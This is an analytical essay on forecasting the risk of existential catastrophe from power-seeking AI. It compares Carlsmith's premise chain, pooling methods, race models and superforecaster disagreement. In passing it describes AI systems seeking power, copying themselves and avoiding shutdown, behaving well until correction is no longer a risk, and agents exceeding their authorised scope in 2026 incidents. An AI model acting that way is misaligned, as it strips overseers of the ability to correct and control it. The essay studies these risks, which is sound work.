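Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent and meets each of ten requirements with 99% probability, and that otherwise it meets each with 30% probability. The chance of survival is then 9.0%, nearly all of it from the case in which humanity is competent. Doubling the list to twenty requirements lowers it only to 8.2%. If the ten requirements had the same average probability but were independent, the chance of survival would be 0.005%. So once Soares grants the correlation, the length of his list hardly matters, and his 90% depends mainly on a single judgement about competence. The pandemic is only one case as evidence for that judgement, and it tested governments more than AI developers. The neglect of alignment is more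 direct evidence, but Soares's low opinion of the existing research depends on his own view of which problems are lethal.

A commenter, titotal, pointed out that Soares assumes an early misaligned AGI would defeat humanity, without stating the assumption or giving it a probability. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, defended it by arguing that human reasoning is weak and easily surpassed. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook 2,500 years of human play at Go after about 72 hours of practice against itself. Go has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice, and neither is true of taking over the world. If Soares's assumption had a probability of 60%, the 91% risk in the invented example would fall to 55%.

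Soares also allows that some items can substitute for others. For example, a very good technical solution could make the organisation's internal politics less important. Humanity might also avoid the alignment problem altogether, perhaps by copying human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. Both possibilities raise the chance of survival, but he says he is pessimistic enough about the alternatives he knows of to keep his estimate of catastrophe above 90%.

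### Linear and log-odds pooling

A sceptic expects the argument for catastrophe to fail more generally. She might think the world usually changes slowly, AI far more capable than people is a long way off, and killing or subduing everyone would be hard even for such a system. In 2023, eleven forecasters with such views gave a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Nine of them were "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

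The next table is illustrative and treats all the figures as risks by 2070. Soares's own figure is above 90%, so the table's 50% represents a milder version of his model.

| Model | Weight | Risk under the model | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain | 0.5 | 5.1% | 2.57% |
| Sceptical model | 0.3 | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| Survival needs many successes | 0.2 | 50% | 10.00% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 12.6% |

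This is linear pooling, which averages the probabilities directly, as the mixture formula does. The total is about two and a half times Carlsmith's estimate, and four fifths of it comes from the model with the smallest weight. In the two-term formula, the same numbers give a 50% chance that Carlsmith's argument is unsound and a 20% risk of catastrophe if it is unsound.

Log-odds pooling is the geometric mean of odds with a weight on each estimate. The log-odds of the three risks are $-2.92$, $-6.72$ and $0$, so

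$$0.5 \times (-2.92) + 0.3 \times (-6.72) + 0.2 \times 0 = -3.48,$$

which converts to 3.0%. The two rules differ by a factor of four on identical inputs, and one is above Carlsmith's 5.1% while the other is below it. They also respond to different changes.

| Change to the illustration | Linear | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 of weight moves from the 50% model to the sceptical one | 7.6% | 1.6% |
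| The 50% model gives 90% instead | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| The sceptical model gives 0.0012% instead of 0.12% | 12.6% | 0.8% |

As with the two experts, lowering an already very low estimate greatly reduces the pooled estimate under log-odds pooling but barely changes it under linear pooling.

Only linear pooling follows from the mixture formula. In 1,000 imagined worlds that match the weights, Carlsmith's chain is right in 500, and about 26 of those end in catastrophe. The sceptical model is right in 300, with less than one catastrophe expected. The 50% model is right in the remaining 200, and 100 of those end in catastrophe. The total is about 126. A forecaster who says 3.0% expects only 30 catastrophes, fewer than the 100 she expects from the 50% model's worlds alone, so her numbers are inconsistent. To reach 3.0% consistently while keeping a weight of 0.5 on Carlsmith's chain, she would have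 to lower the weight on the 50% model from 0.2 to less than 0.01.

Log-odds pooling instead treats each number as a forecast by someone who holds part of the relevant evidence, and its weights measure how much each forecast should count, not how likely a model is to be right. That can be a sensible way to combine people's opinions, but for rival models it would remove the effect that Ord and colleagues describe. They imagine a reader who thinks it 90% likely that their method is wrong and that she should accept the report's one in a billion, and 10% likely that she should use their one in a million. Linear pooling gives her about one in ten million. Log-odds pooling would give two in a billion, as though their argument were almost irrelevant.

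One objection to linear pooling was that the answer depends on whether experts combine their forecasts before or after seeing new evidence. If two experts give 10% and 1%, and the evidence is twice as likely when the event is coming, the answer is 10.4% if they combine before and 10.1% if they combine after. For models, this discrepancy disappears when the forecaster updates the weights too. The evidence was slightly more likely under the model that gave 10% than under the one that gave 1%, so the first model's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.52, and the answer is 10.4% in either order.

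### A race between catastrophe and alignment

Carlsmith and Soares both describe conditions that either hold or don't, and pay little attention to their order. Froolow, who had simulated the survey answers, built a model in 2023 in which order decides the outcome. A reader of his earlier essay had objected that requiring every premise to be true biases the answer, and that averaging over less restrictive models would raise the risk substantially. Froolow replied that a different structure could also lower the risk. He reviewed what people had written on three forums and found only one fully specified structure, Carlsmith's.

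He compares Carlsmith's chain to a hurdles race with one runner. If AI clears every hurdle, humanity loses. Froolow adds competitors, because an AI catastrophe can't happen if something else has already destroyed humanity or if researchers have already made AI safe. His model has three of them:

- **Out-of-control AI** follows Carlsmith's steps, with AI always invented before 2070.
- **Alignment** finishes when researchers find a solution so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero.
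- **Unrelated catastrophe** covers other causes of extinction, permanent totalitarian rule, and people deliberately using AI to destroy or subjugate humanity.

Each step has a probability and a duration. The computer draws the durations at random from the answers to Froolow's 2022 survey, simulates the race thousands of times, and counts how often each competitor finishes first. Froolow fixed the steps' probabilities at their averages so that any change in the result would come from the model's structure and not from the sampling method he had used before.

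The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%, though Froolow at one point calls this an increase of about 30%.

The survey dates explain most of it. The respondents' median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, a few years before their median date for alignment, 2060. But the answers varied widely, and about a fifth of respondents expected alignment first, which a comparison of the medians alone would miss. Suppose, for example, that catastrophe would come in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and alignment in 2050, 2060 or 2070, with each date equally likely. The median for catastrophe is five years earlier, yet catastrophe comes first in only six of the nine combinations. Multiplying 9.8% by two thirds gives 6.5%, close to Froolow's result.

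Because the model includes timing, it can also estimate how delay affects risk, which a chain can't. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to work on alignment. Froolow calculates that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, though he doubts that the model is sophisticated enough to support that figure.

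Part of the fall only moved probability to other disasters, such as nuclear war, that happen before an AI catastrophe can. Double counting is also a risk, as it was with dependence. A respondent who judged how likely AI is to disempower humanity may already have allowed for researchers solving alignment in time, and the race would then subtract that possibility again. Carlsmith did allow for it, noting in his explanation of the 40% for premise 3 that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. So cutting his 5.1% by a third, to 3.4%, would probably be a mistake.

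Froolow acknowledges several weaknesses in his model. It treats alignment as a single event, although progress might come in steps. It also assumes that time is what limits alignment research, when money or expertise might matter more, and it ignores the possibility that governments will speed up or slow down funding as they see the danger grow. Carlsmith's chain avoids these potential errors because it makes none of these assumptions, whereas Froolow says his own model is in danger of being "simple, compelling and wrong". Some of his survey questions were ambiguous, and none were about catastrophe by 2070. To stay close to Carlsmith's structure, he also modelled the race as a decision tree, although modelling textbooks advise against using one for events that depend on time.

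He claims only that his model is better suited than Carlsmith's to questions with a date in them, not that it is better overall. In an exploratory version, researchers could also avert catastrophe by inventing a test for misalignment before anyone gave AI systems much power. This shifted much more probability from catastrophe to alignment, and he guesses that a plausible model of alignment in several steps could halve the risk again. Weighting his two structures equally gives 8.25%. That change is small compared with the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates, so for most forecasters the weight they give a model like Soares's will matter more than how they treat time.

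### Where the weights come from

Statisticians who average over models normally learn the weights from data. In Bayesian model averaging, each model starts with a prior weight, and data $D$ change it according to how well the model predicted them:

$$P(M_i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid M_i)\,P(M_i)}{\sum_j P(D \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}.$$

With enough data, the forecaster's prior weights would stop mattering much. The few data available here barely change them, because no catastrophe has happened and every serious model predicted that none would have happened yet. Suppose the 50% model had given a 5% chance of catastrophe by now and the other two had given almost none. The absence of a catastrophe so far would lower the 50% model's weight only from 0.20 to 0.19.

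Giving every model equal weight is not neutral, because the result depends on which models are included. Equal weights on the three models in the illustration give 18.4%. Adding Carlsmith's three-premise version as a fourth model, again with equal weights, lowers the estimate to 15.0% without any new evidence about AI.

Smaller events could stand in for the missing data. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against what it implies about milder and more common disasters. For example, suppose the probability of a serious accident by 2035 in which AI systems resist being shut down is 30% under Carlsmith's chain, 5% under the sceptical model and 60% under the 50% model. If the accident happens, the weights become 0.53, 0.05 and 0.42, and the total rises from 12.6% to 23.8%, even if the risk under each model stays the same. If it doesn't happen, the total falls to 8.2%. But few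 people who propose a model of AI catastrophe also write down what it predicts for the next ten years. Someone else then has to guess those figures, and may choose ones that favour the model they already prefer.

Another possible substitute is the forecasting record of the people who hold each view. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about both near-term events and long-term risks. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So this record gives no good reason to favour either the worried or the unworried forecasters.

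The results on AI alone look more useful. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the domain experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. If a forecaster used the ratio of the two four-measure averages to divide the sceptical model's weight by 2.5 before rescaling, the total in the illustration would rise from 12.6% to about 15%. That adjustment is probably too large, because the four measures are closely related and show how fast AI improves, which bears much more on Carlsmith's first premise than on whether people can control the results. The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, where they overestimated progress.

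### Models nobody has thought of

The weights in a mixture add up to 1 only if the list of models is complete. No list of theories about AI is complete, so forecasters usually add a catch-all entry for everything they haven't thought of.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of protection and suggest allowing for other ways that humanity might survive. Grossi raises two problems with such a catch-all. The first is that the forecaster doesn't know how many unknown ways to survive it should contain. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 6.25%, and a catch-all layer with the same chance halves it to 3.125%. But if the catch-all contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk is $6.25\% \times 0.5^4 = 0.39\%$. The second problem is that people seldom foresee what a technology will become. Engineers first developed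 the steam engine largely to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones.

The other problem he raises is that unknown possibilities may interact with known ones, so the failure of an unlisted protection might make alignment or oversight more likely to fail too. He concludes that a forecaster probably can't give a number or even a range for the total risk, only a figure conditional on what the catch-all contains.

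Grossi's calculation can only lower the risk, because everything in his catch-all is a way to survive. There may be unknown ways to be destroyed as well. In a mixture, a catch-all model with weight $w_0$ and risk $r_0$ allows for both:

$$P(C) = (1 - w_0) \times 12.6\% + w_0 r_0.$$

If $w_0$ is 0.2, the total is 10.1% if catastrophe is impossible under the unknown models and 30.1% if it is certain under them. This range is wide, but it still bounds the total, so Grossi's conclusion is too strong for anyone willing to put an upper limit on $w_0$. He could fairly reply that nobody knows how to set that limit either.

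A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by working backwards from a decision, as Ord and colleagues do for the Large Hadron Collider. They ask how low the chance of disaster given a flawed safety argument would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable, rather than estimating that chance. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They think nobody could claim it is that low without a further argument.

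The same method works with the Future Fund's 3% threshold, though the comparison is loose because the fund's question assumed AGI. In the illustration, unknown models would need a combined weight of at least 76% to bring the total down to 3%, even if they carried no risk. For someone who started with only Carlsmith's 5.1%, a weight of 42% on risk-free models would be enough.

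## Finding the premises that carry the estimate

A forecaster with limited time should work first on the premise that matters most, which people often call the weakest. "Weakest" can mean the least probable premise, the one with the thinnest evidence, the most disputed one, or the one whose revision would change the result most, and these can be different premises. In Carlsmith's argument, premises 3 and 5 share the lowest probability, 40%. Premise 6 has the highest, 95%, yet Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about it very much.

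The multiplication itself doesn't favour any premise. If the probability of premise $i$ changes by some proportion, the total $P$ changes by the same proportion:

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} = \frac{\Delta p_i}{p_i}.$$

Cutting any one of the six figures by a tenth of its value lowers the total from 5.1% to 4.6%, but the figures differ in how far they can rise before reaching 100%.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Total if the premise is certain | Total if evidence adds 1 to its log-odds |
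|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| 3. Alignment is difficult | 40% | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 5.3% |

The last column compares the effects of equally strong evidence about different premises. A small shift in a premise's log-odds changes the total by a proportion equal to $1 - p_i$ times the shift. That multiplier is 0.60 for premises 3 and 5 but only 0.05 for premise 6, so even good evidence for premise 6 would barely raise the total.

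Lowering a premise's probability has no such limit. Halving the probability of premise 6 halves the total, just as halving that of premise 3 does, and setting any premise's probability to zero makes the total zero. So a high probability makes a premise unimportant only if the forecaster is confident that it won't be revised down.

### Ranges from Carlsmith's reviewers

To find which premise affects the estimate most in practice, an analyst needs to know how far each premise's probability might plausibly move. Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report, and nine of the reviewers gave a number for all six premises, so their answers can supply a range for each.

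The simplest method is to vary the probability of one premise at a time across its range while holding the other five at Carlsmith's figures. Analysts usually draw the results as a "tornado chart", a funnel-shaped stack of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. The third column of the next table gives the ends of each bar, leaving out the highest and lowest answer to each question.

Variance-based measures move all the premises at once. If $Y$ is the total and $X_i$ is the uncertain probability of premise $i$, the first-order index is

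$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

This is the share of the variance in the total that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned the right value for that premise alone. A second measure, the total-effect index, is the share that would remain if she learned the right value for every premise *except* that one. The figures in the two columns on the right come from all nine answers to each question, with the premises sampled independently.

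| Premise | Lowest, median and highest answer | Carlsmith's total across the trimmed range | First-order share | Total-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25%, 65%, 90% | 2.4% to 6.1% | 7% | 16% |
| 2 | 20%, 80%, 90% | 3.2% to 5.8% | 7% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.1%, 65%, 80% | 1.9% to 9.6% | 17% | 34% |
| 4 | 10%, 63%, 90% | 2.4% to 7.1% | 13% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.5%, 50%, 95% | 2.6% to 11.6% | 21% | 40% |
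| 6 | 50%, 90%, 98% | 3.8% to 5.3% | 2% | 5% |

Premise 5 ranks first and premise 3 second under both methods. The first-order shares add up to 67%. The remaining third comes from interactions, because a high figure for premise 5 adds more to the overall estimate when the other figures are also high.

This ranking depends on measuring the total in percentage points. If we use the total's logarithm instead, premise 3 accounts for 56% of the variance and premise 5 for 32%. That is mostly because one reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, put premise 3 at 0.1%. Without him, premise 4 comes first, at 36%, because an anonymous reviewer put it at 10%. The logarithmic measure isn't much use for setting priorities, because removing one reviewer can change which premise comes first.

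### Why moving one premise at a time misleads

Both methods don't account for correlations between reviewers' answers on different premises. Five of the nine reviewers put premise 3 at 65% or more, and the other four put it at 50% or less. On premise 5, the five averaged 76% and the four averaged 25%. A bar that moves premise 3 and holds premise 5 at 40% therefore leaves out most of the difference between the two groups.

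Premise 3 averages 26% among the four reviewers and 73% among the five. Changing Carlsmith's figure from the lower average to the higher, with everything else fixed, raises his total from 3.4% to 9.4%, a factor of about three. Multiplying each reviewer's own six answers gives an average total of 1.1% among the four and 19.2% among the five, a factor of 17.

Independent sampling has the same fault. It gives a mean total of 5.6%, half the 11.2% from keeping each reviewer's answers together, and less than a quarter of the variance. Knowing only which of the two groups a reviewer belongs to would remove 38% of the variance in the real totals, while knowing the exact value of premise 3 would remove 17% under independent sampling. Some of that 38% belongs to the other premises, since a high answer on premise 3 also helps predict the answers on 4 and 5. With dependent inputs, the first-order shares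 can overlap in this way and add up to more than 100%.

These links are across people, and nine people is a very small sample. A single forecaster has to ask which of her later conditional probabilities she would also change if she changed her mind about premise 3. If she raises her probability for premise 3 because of the common factor from the network of hard and easy worlds, she should probably raise those for premises 4 and 5 as well.

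Disagreement about individual premises can also arise partly from how people divide the risk between them. The anonymous reviewer who put premise 4 at 10% was optimistic that early warnings would prevent large failures, but put premise 5 at 90%. Leopold Aschenbrenner put premise 4 at 65% and premise 5 at only 20%, because he thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily, with help from other AI and control over computing power, unless capabilities jumped suddenly. Multiplying the two premises gives 9% for the anonymous reviewer and 13% for Aschenbrenner. A tornado chart would show them far apart on both premises, although they nearly agree about how often misaligned systems would end up disempowering humanity. Merging premises 4 and 5 before comparing people's answers would avoid this.

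Froolow looked for the decisive premise by comparing the answers behind low and high totals, which he simulated from his survey of 42 people. He called totals below 3% "safe" worlds and totals above 35% "dangerous" ones. The answers about incentives were much the same in both groups, so settling that question wouldn't help much to tell a safe world from a dangerous one. Alignment difficulty separated the groups better, since almost no dangerous total included an answer below about 20%.

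Two questions separated the groups best. The first was whether somebody would deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task. He set this question aside because an AI used that way could kill most people without ever being out of control. The second was containment, meaning whether an AI that had gained some power would go on to disempower humanity. The dividing line on that question was a probability of about 50%. He concluded that funders would learn more from studying containment than from studying any other step.

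This agrees with the reviewers' ranking, but partly because of how the simulation works. When independently sampled answers are multiplied together, a question with widely spread answers will separate high totals from low ones whatever it is about. Froolow also noted that containment was the only question on which experts and non-experts differed much, and that it seemed to drive almost all of the difference between their totals. On a log scale, it accounts for about 62% of that difference. His advice to study containment still seems good, though the simulation can't show whether studying the question could settle it.

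### Where superforecasters part ways with Carlsmith

A larger group has estimated the same six premises. Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting teams, asked 21 superforecasters to review the report and answer the reviewers' questions. They first worked alone, then compared and challenged one another's forecasts on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added theirs. Everyone could revise their forecasts a final time in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

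The medians multiply to about 0.2%, so Carlsmith's total is about 25 times as high. Taking logarithms turns the ratio of the two products into a sum, with one term for each premise:

$$\ln\frac{5.14\%}{0.209\%} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \ln\frac{p_i^{\text{Carlsmith}}}{p_i^{\text{super}}} = 3.20.$$

Dividing each term by 3.20 gives that premise's share of the gap.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs | Share of the gap |
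|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −6% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −4% |
| 3. Alignment is difficult | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −12% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8.0 | 65% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 27% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, which is why those shares are negative. Their first four figures multiply to a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below his 13.5%. Almost all of the disagreement is about what happens after that. Carlsmith puts the chance that such damage leads to humanity's disempowerment at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%.

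The share for premise 6 is harder to interpret. When the superforecasters worked alone, nine of the 21 put the premise at 95% or higher and eight put it at 20% or lower, so few of them gave an answer near the median. Carlsmith sees the premise as largely a question of ethics, which he gives as a further reason not to defer to the superforecasters on it. Some of them may also have misread it. If they had accepted his 95% for this premise, their product would be 0.5%, still only a tenth of his.

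The gap widened during discussion. The superforecasters' medians from the stage when they worked alone multiply to 0.9%, and most of the later fall came from premise 5, which dropped from 13.5% to 5%, and premise 6, which dropped from 76.5% to 40%. The group changed between the two dates, so discussion may not account for the whole fall. A product of medians also needn't match anyone's overall estimate, and the superforecasters' direct estimate was higher, at 1%.

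Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. He found most of the written arguments unpersuasive, was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on questions several decades out, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he conceded that he should lower it at least a little, because he would have raised it if they had given higher numbers.

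### The premise with the thinnest evidence

Disagreement about premise 5 doesn't mean it has the weakest evidence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual case for premises 3 and 4 relies on a claim nobody has established. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals will find some of the same means useful, and power is the standard example.

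Thorstad separates three versions of this claim. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger version is that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe requires, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with slightly bad goals might be similar. For example, one that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned, but that would give it no reason to take over the world.

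He grants that training can produce unintended goals and that people may fail to notice them. But he objects that the known examples come mostly from simple systems and involve small failures, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. He also asked a language model, GPT-4o, what it would do if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It answered that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up experiments. This is weak evidence about premise 4, because a system can answer a moral question correctly and still act differently during a long task.

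Carlsmith's premises also don't require the strongest version of instrumental convergence that Thorstad discusses. Premise 4 requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power, and the damage can come from many systems together. If one developer in fifty builds a system with dangerous goals, premise 4 could be true even if instrumental convergence is false of most systems. But Carlsmith still has to explain why those few systems would go so far in seeking power, and Thorstad's criticism is strong on this point.

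The gap in the argument leaves premise 3 poorly supported, which would justify a wide range around 40%. It doesn't by itself justify Thorstad's 0.1%, which requires positive reasons to think that aligned systems will be easy to build or that misaligned ones will be unattractive to deploy. Using 0.1% for premise 3 and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives a total of about 0.01%.

### Searching for questions that would close the gap

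An alternative is to ask people who disagree what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues did this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 22 participants over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were concerned about AI and eleven were sceptical (the sceptics' median supplied the sceptical model in the mixture above). The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism community. Both groups read, made forecasts, and argued in writing and on video calls. The concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours on the project, and the sceptics spent a median of 80.

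Neither side persuaded the other. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

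The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of catastrophe the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant's estimate and a typical sceptic's from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

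There is a mathematical reason to expect small numbers here. A forecaster's probability today is the average of the probabilities she expects to hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Two forecasters who agree on how likely a "yes" is should therefore expect the gap between them to be the same, on average, after the answer as before it, unless the answer would reverse which of them is higher. They can expect the question to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely a "yes" is.

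Suppose a concerned forecaster whose estimate is 25% expects a "yes" with 80% probability, and would move to 27% on a "yes" and 17% on a "no". A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% expects a "yes" with 20% probability, and would move to 0.4% on a "yes" and 0.025% on a "no". If the sceptic's 20% is right, the average gap between them after the answer falls from 24.9 percentage points to 18.9. If the concerned forecaster's 80% is right, it falls only to 24.7. Most of the possible convergence comes from the concerned forecaster lowering their estimate when the answer is not the "yes" they expected.

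The two groups in the study disagreed mainly about later events. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

The best cruxes also differed between the groups, with the concerned participants' mostly about alignment research, which bears on premise 3, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, which bear on premises 4 and 5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups. This fits the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's questions, where premises 1 and 2 did not help explain why their total was lower. The comparison is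 rough because the study counted extinction and a near-permanent collapse of population or the economy as existential catastrophes, but not disempowerment alone.

Several cruxes together might resolve more than 5% of the disagreement, but these results don't show their combined effect. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, says it did not measure how the cruxes depend on each other. If METR finds power-seeking traits, AI can presumably also write and deploy other AI systems, so learning the second would shift forecasts less once the first was known. The institute had hoped to find stronger cruxes, but it points out that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

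### Testing the premises against 2026

Premises 1 and 2 look much more likely to be true now than when Carlsmith wrote in 2021. Companies now sell general-purpose agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so his doubt that such agents would be useful is much weaker. An APS system has to do more than plan, but there are still 44 years until 2070 to build one.

Setting both premises to 100% raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 9.9%, and setting them to 95% each raises it to 8.9%. That is a large revision for anyone who shares his other four figures, but the superforecasters' product rises trivially, from 0.2% to 0.3%. The ratio of his total to theirs would grow from 25 to 34, because they had already put both premises higher than he did.

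Even for Carlsmith, 9.9% may be too low, because it changes only the first two premises. His 40% for premise 3 allowed for up to 50 years of alignment research, and researchers won't have had that long if APS systems arrive within a few years. Raising premise 3 to 50% for this reason would bring the total to 12.4%.

Premise 4 is harder to test. AI agents have acted outside their authorised scope in several incidents this year, but these fall well short of what Carlsmith describes. The premise covers only deployed systems, so a failure in a test or a training run doesn't count. The systems must also seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and an agent can exceed its authority for other reasons, such as a vague instruction or a badly configured test. The damage must exceed $1 trillion in 2021 dollars. For comparison, Carlsmith cites estimates of about $770 billion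 for Chernobyl and $16 trillion for COVID-19 in the United States. No AI incident has caused damage anywhere near that range, but premise 4 counts damage collectively, so a thousand incidents costing $1 billion each would reach the threshold.

The incidents show that agents sometimes cross limits their developers set, and that safeguards can fail. This should matter most to people who doubted that such behaviour would occur in practice. The incidents also come close to the evidence that sceptics in the 2023 study said would change their views, at least where investigators can show that the agent was seeking resources or control.

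The incidents matter less for Carlsmith's own 65%, because he had already assumed that smaller accidents would come first. On that assumption, the incidents were likely whether or not the premise is true. If, for example, they had a 90% chance of occurring when premise 4 is true and an 80% chance when it is false, observing them raises the premise's probability from 65% to 68% and the total from 5.1% to 5.3%. A superforecaster who gave the premise 25% and thought the incidents twice as likely if it is true as if it is false would move to 40%.

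How people respond to the incidents should be more informative, because premise 4 requires their response to be inadequate. Carlsmith describes how a frightening failure could lead to recalls, new laws, international agreements or bans, and he cites the retreat from nuclear power after high-profile accidents as a precedent. He also says the response could fall short because capabilities advance too fast for anyone to learn from mistakes, careful developers lose ground to careless ones, or a misaligned system behaves well until it no longer risks correction.

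The quality of the response also affects premise 5, so the probabilities of premises 4 and 5 should move together. For example, Carlsmith's original total would fall to 2.0% if a strong response lowered premise 4 to 40% and premise 5 to 25%, and rise to 8.7% if a weak response raised them to 80% and 55%.

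## Comparing the staged result with a direct overall judgement

Besides correcting the premises or the model that connects them, a forecaster can compare the staged estimate with a direct estimate of the same catastrophe's probability. A direct estimate avoids the errors that come from multiplying stages but has its own errors, so when the two disagree, the forecaster has to work out which one to change.

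Calibration normally means something stricter than this comparison, though people sometimes call the comparison a calibration check. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which sixty-six people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100:1, they were right 73% of the time, but good calibration would have required 99%. At 1,000:1, they were right 81% of the time.

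The experimenters could check those answers against death statistics, but nobody can yet check a forecast of catastrophe by 2070. Touzet and colleagues recommend calibrating experts when asking them for probabilities, and questions with known answers can show whether someone is generally overconfident. In the Forecasting Research Institute's data, however, accuracy on near-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Comparing a staged estimate with a direct one therefore tests only whether the two judgements are consistent, and both could be wrong even if they agree.

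### A procedure for reconciling the two numbers

1. Write down the direct estimate before working through the stages, for the same event by the same date.
2. Multiply the stages, convert both results to log-odds, and subtract.
3. Look for a premise, an omitted route or a difference in definition that explains the gap.
4. Revise whichever number the explanation counts against. If no explanation turns up, average the two.

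The order in step 1 matters because a forecaster who has just multiplied the stage probabilities and got 5% will find it hard to forget that number. Carlsmith had this difficulty with his three-premise version because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

The next table illustrates the procedure with Carlsmith's 5.1% and two direct estimates from 2023, 20% from the concerned group and 0.12% from the sceptical group. It treats the groups' estimates as risks by 2070, although the groups were forecasting to 2100.

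| | Direct estimate of 20% | Direct estimate of 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from 5.1% in percentage points | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Gap in log-odds | 1.53 | 3.81 |
| Equal average of the log-odds | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Equal average of the probabilities | 12.6% | 2.6% |

In percentage points, the sceptics are much closer to Carlsmith than the concerned group is, but in log-odds they are more than twice as far from him. This is because his odds of catastrophe are 45 times theirs, while the concerned group's odds are about 4.6 times his. Averaging log-odds suits this task better than it suited combining rival causal models, because the two numbers here are opinions.

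A forecaster should try step 3 before averaging the two estimates. Suppose the 20% is her own direct estimate. Raising one premise can't close the gap, because making either premise 3 or premise 5 certain raises the product only to 12.8%. She could reach 20% by setting both to 79%. Or she could keep all six premises as they are and add a leak term of 15.7%, the chance of catastrophe if Carlsmith's chain fails. With the leak term, about three quarters of her total would come from routes he doesn't list. If she believes neither the higher premises nor the leak term, her 20% is probably too high.

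Much of the gap may come from differences in the time horizon and age of the estimates. In TD_Pilditch's network, the risk by 2100 was 1.4 higher in log-odds than the risk by 2070, which is nearly as much as the whole gap here. A direct estimate made in 2026 also reflects the progress since 2021 that has made premises 1 and 2 look more likely. Setting both premises to 100% closes 0.70 of the 1.53 gap. Premises 3 and 5 would then need to be only 57% each to bring the total to 20%.

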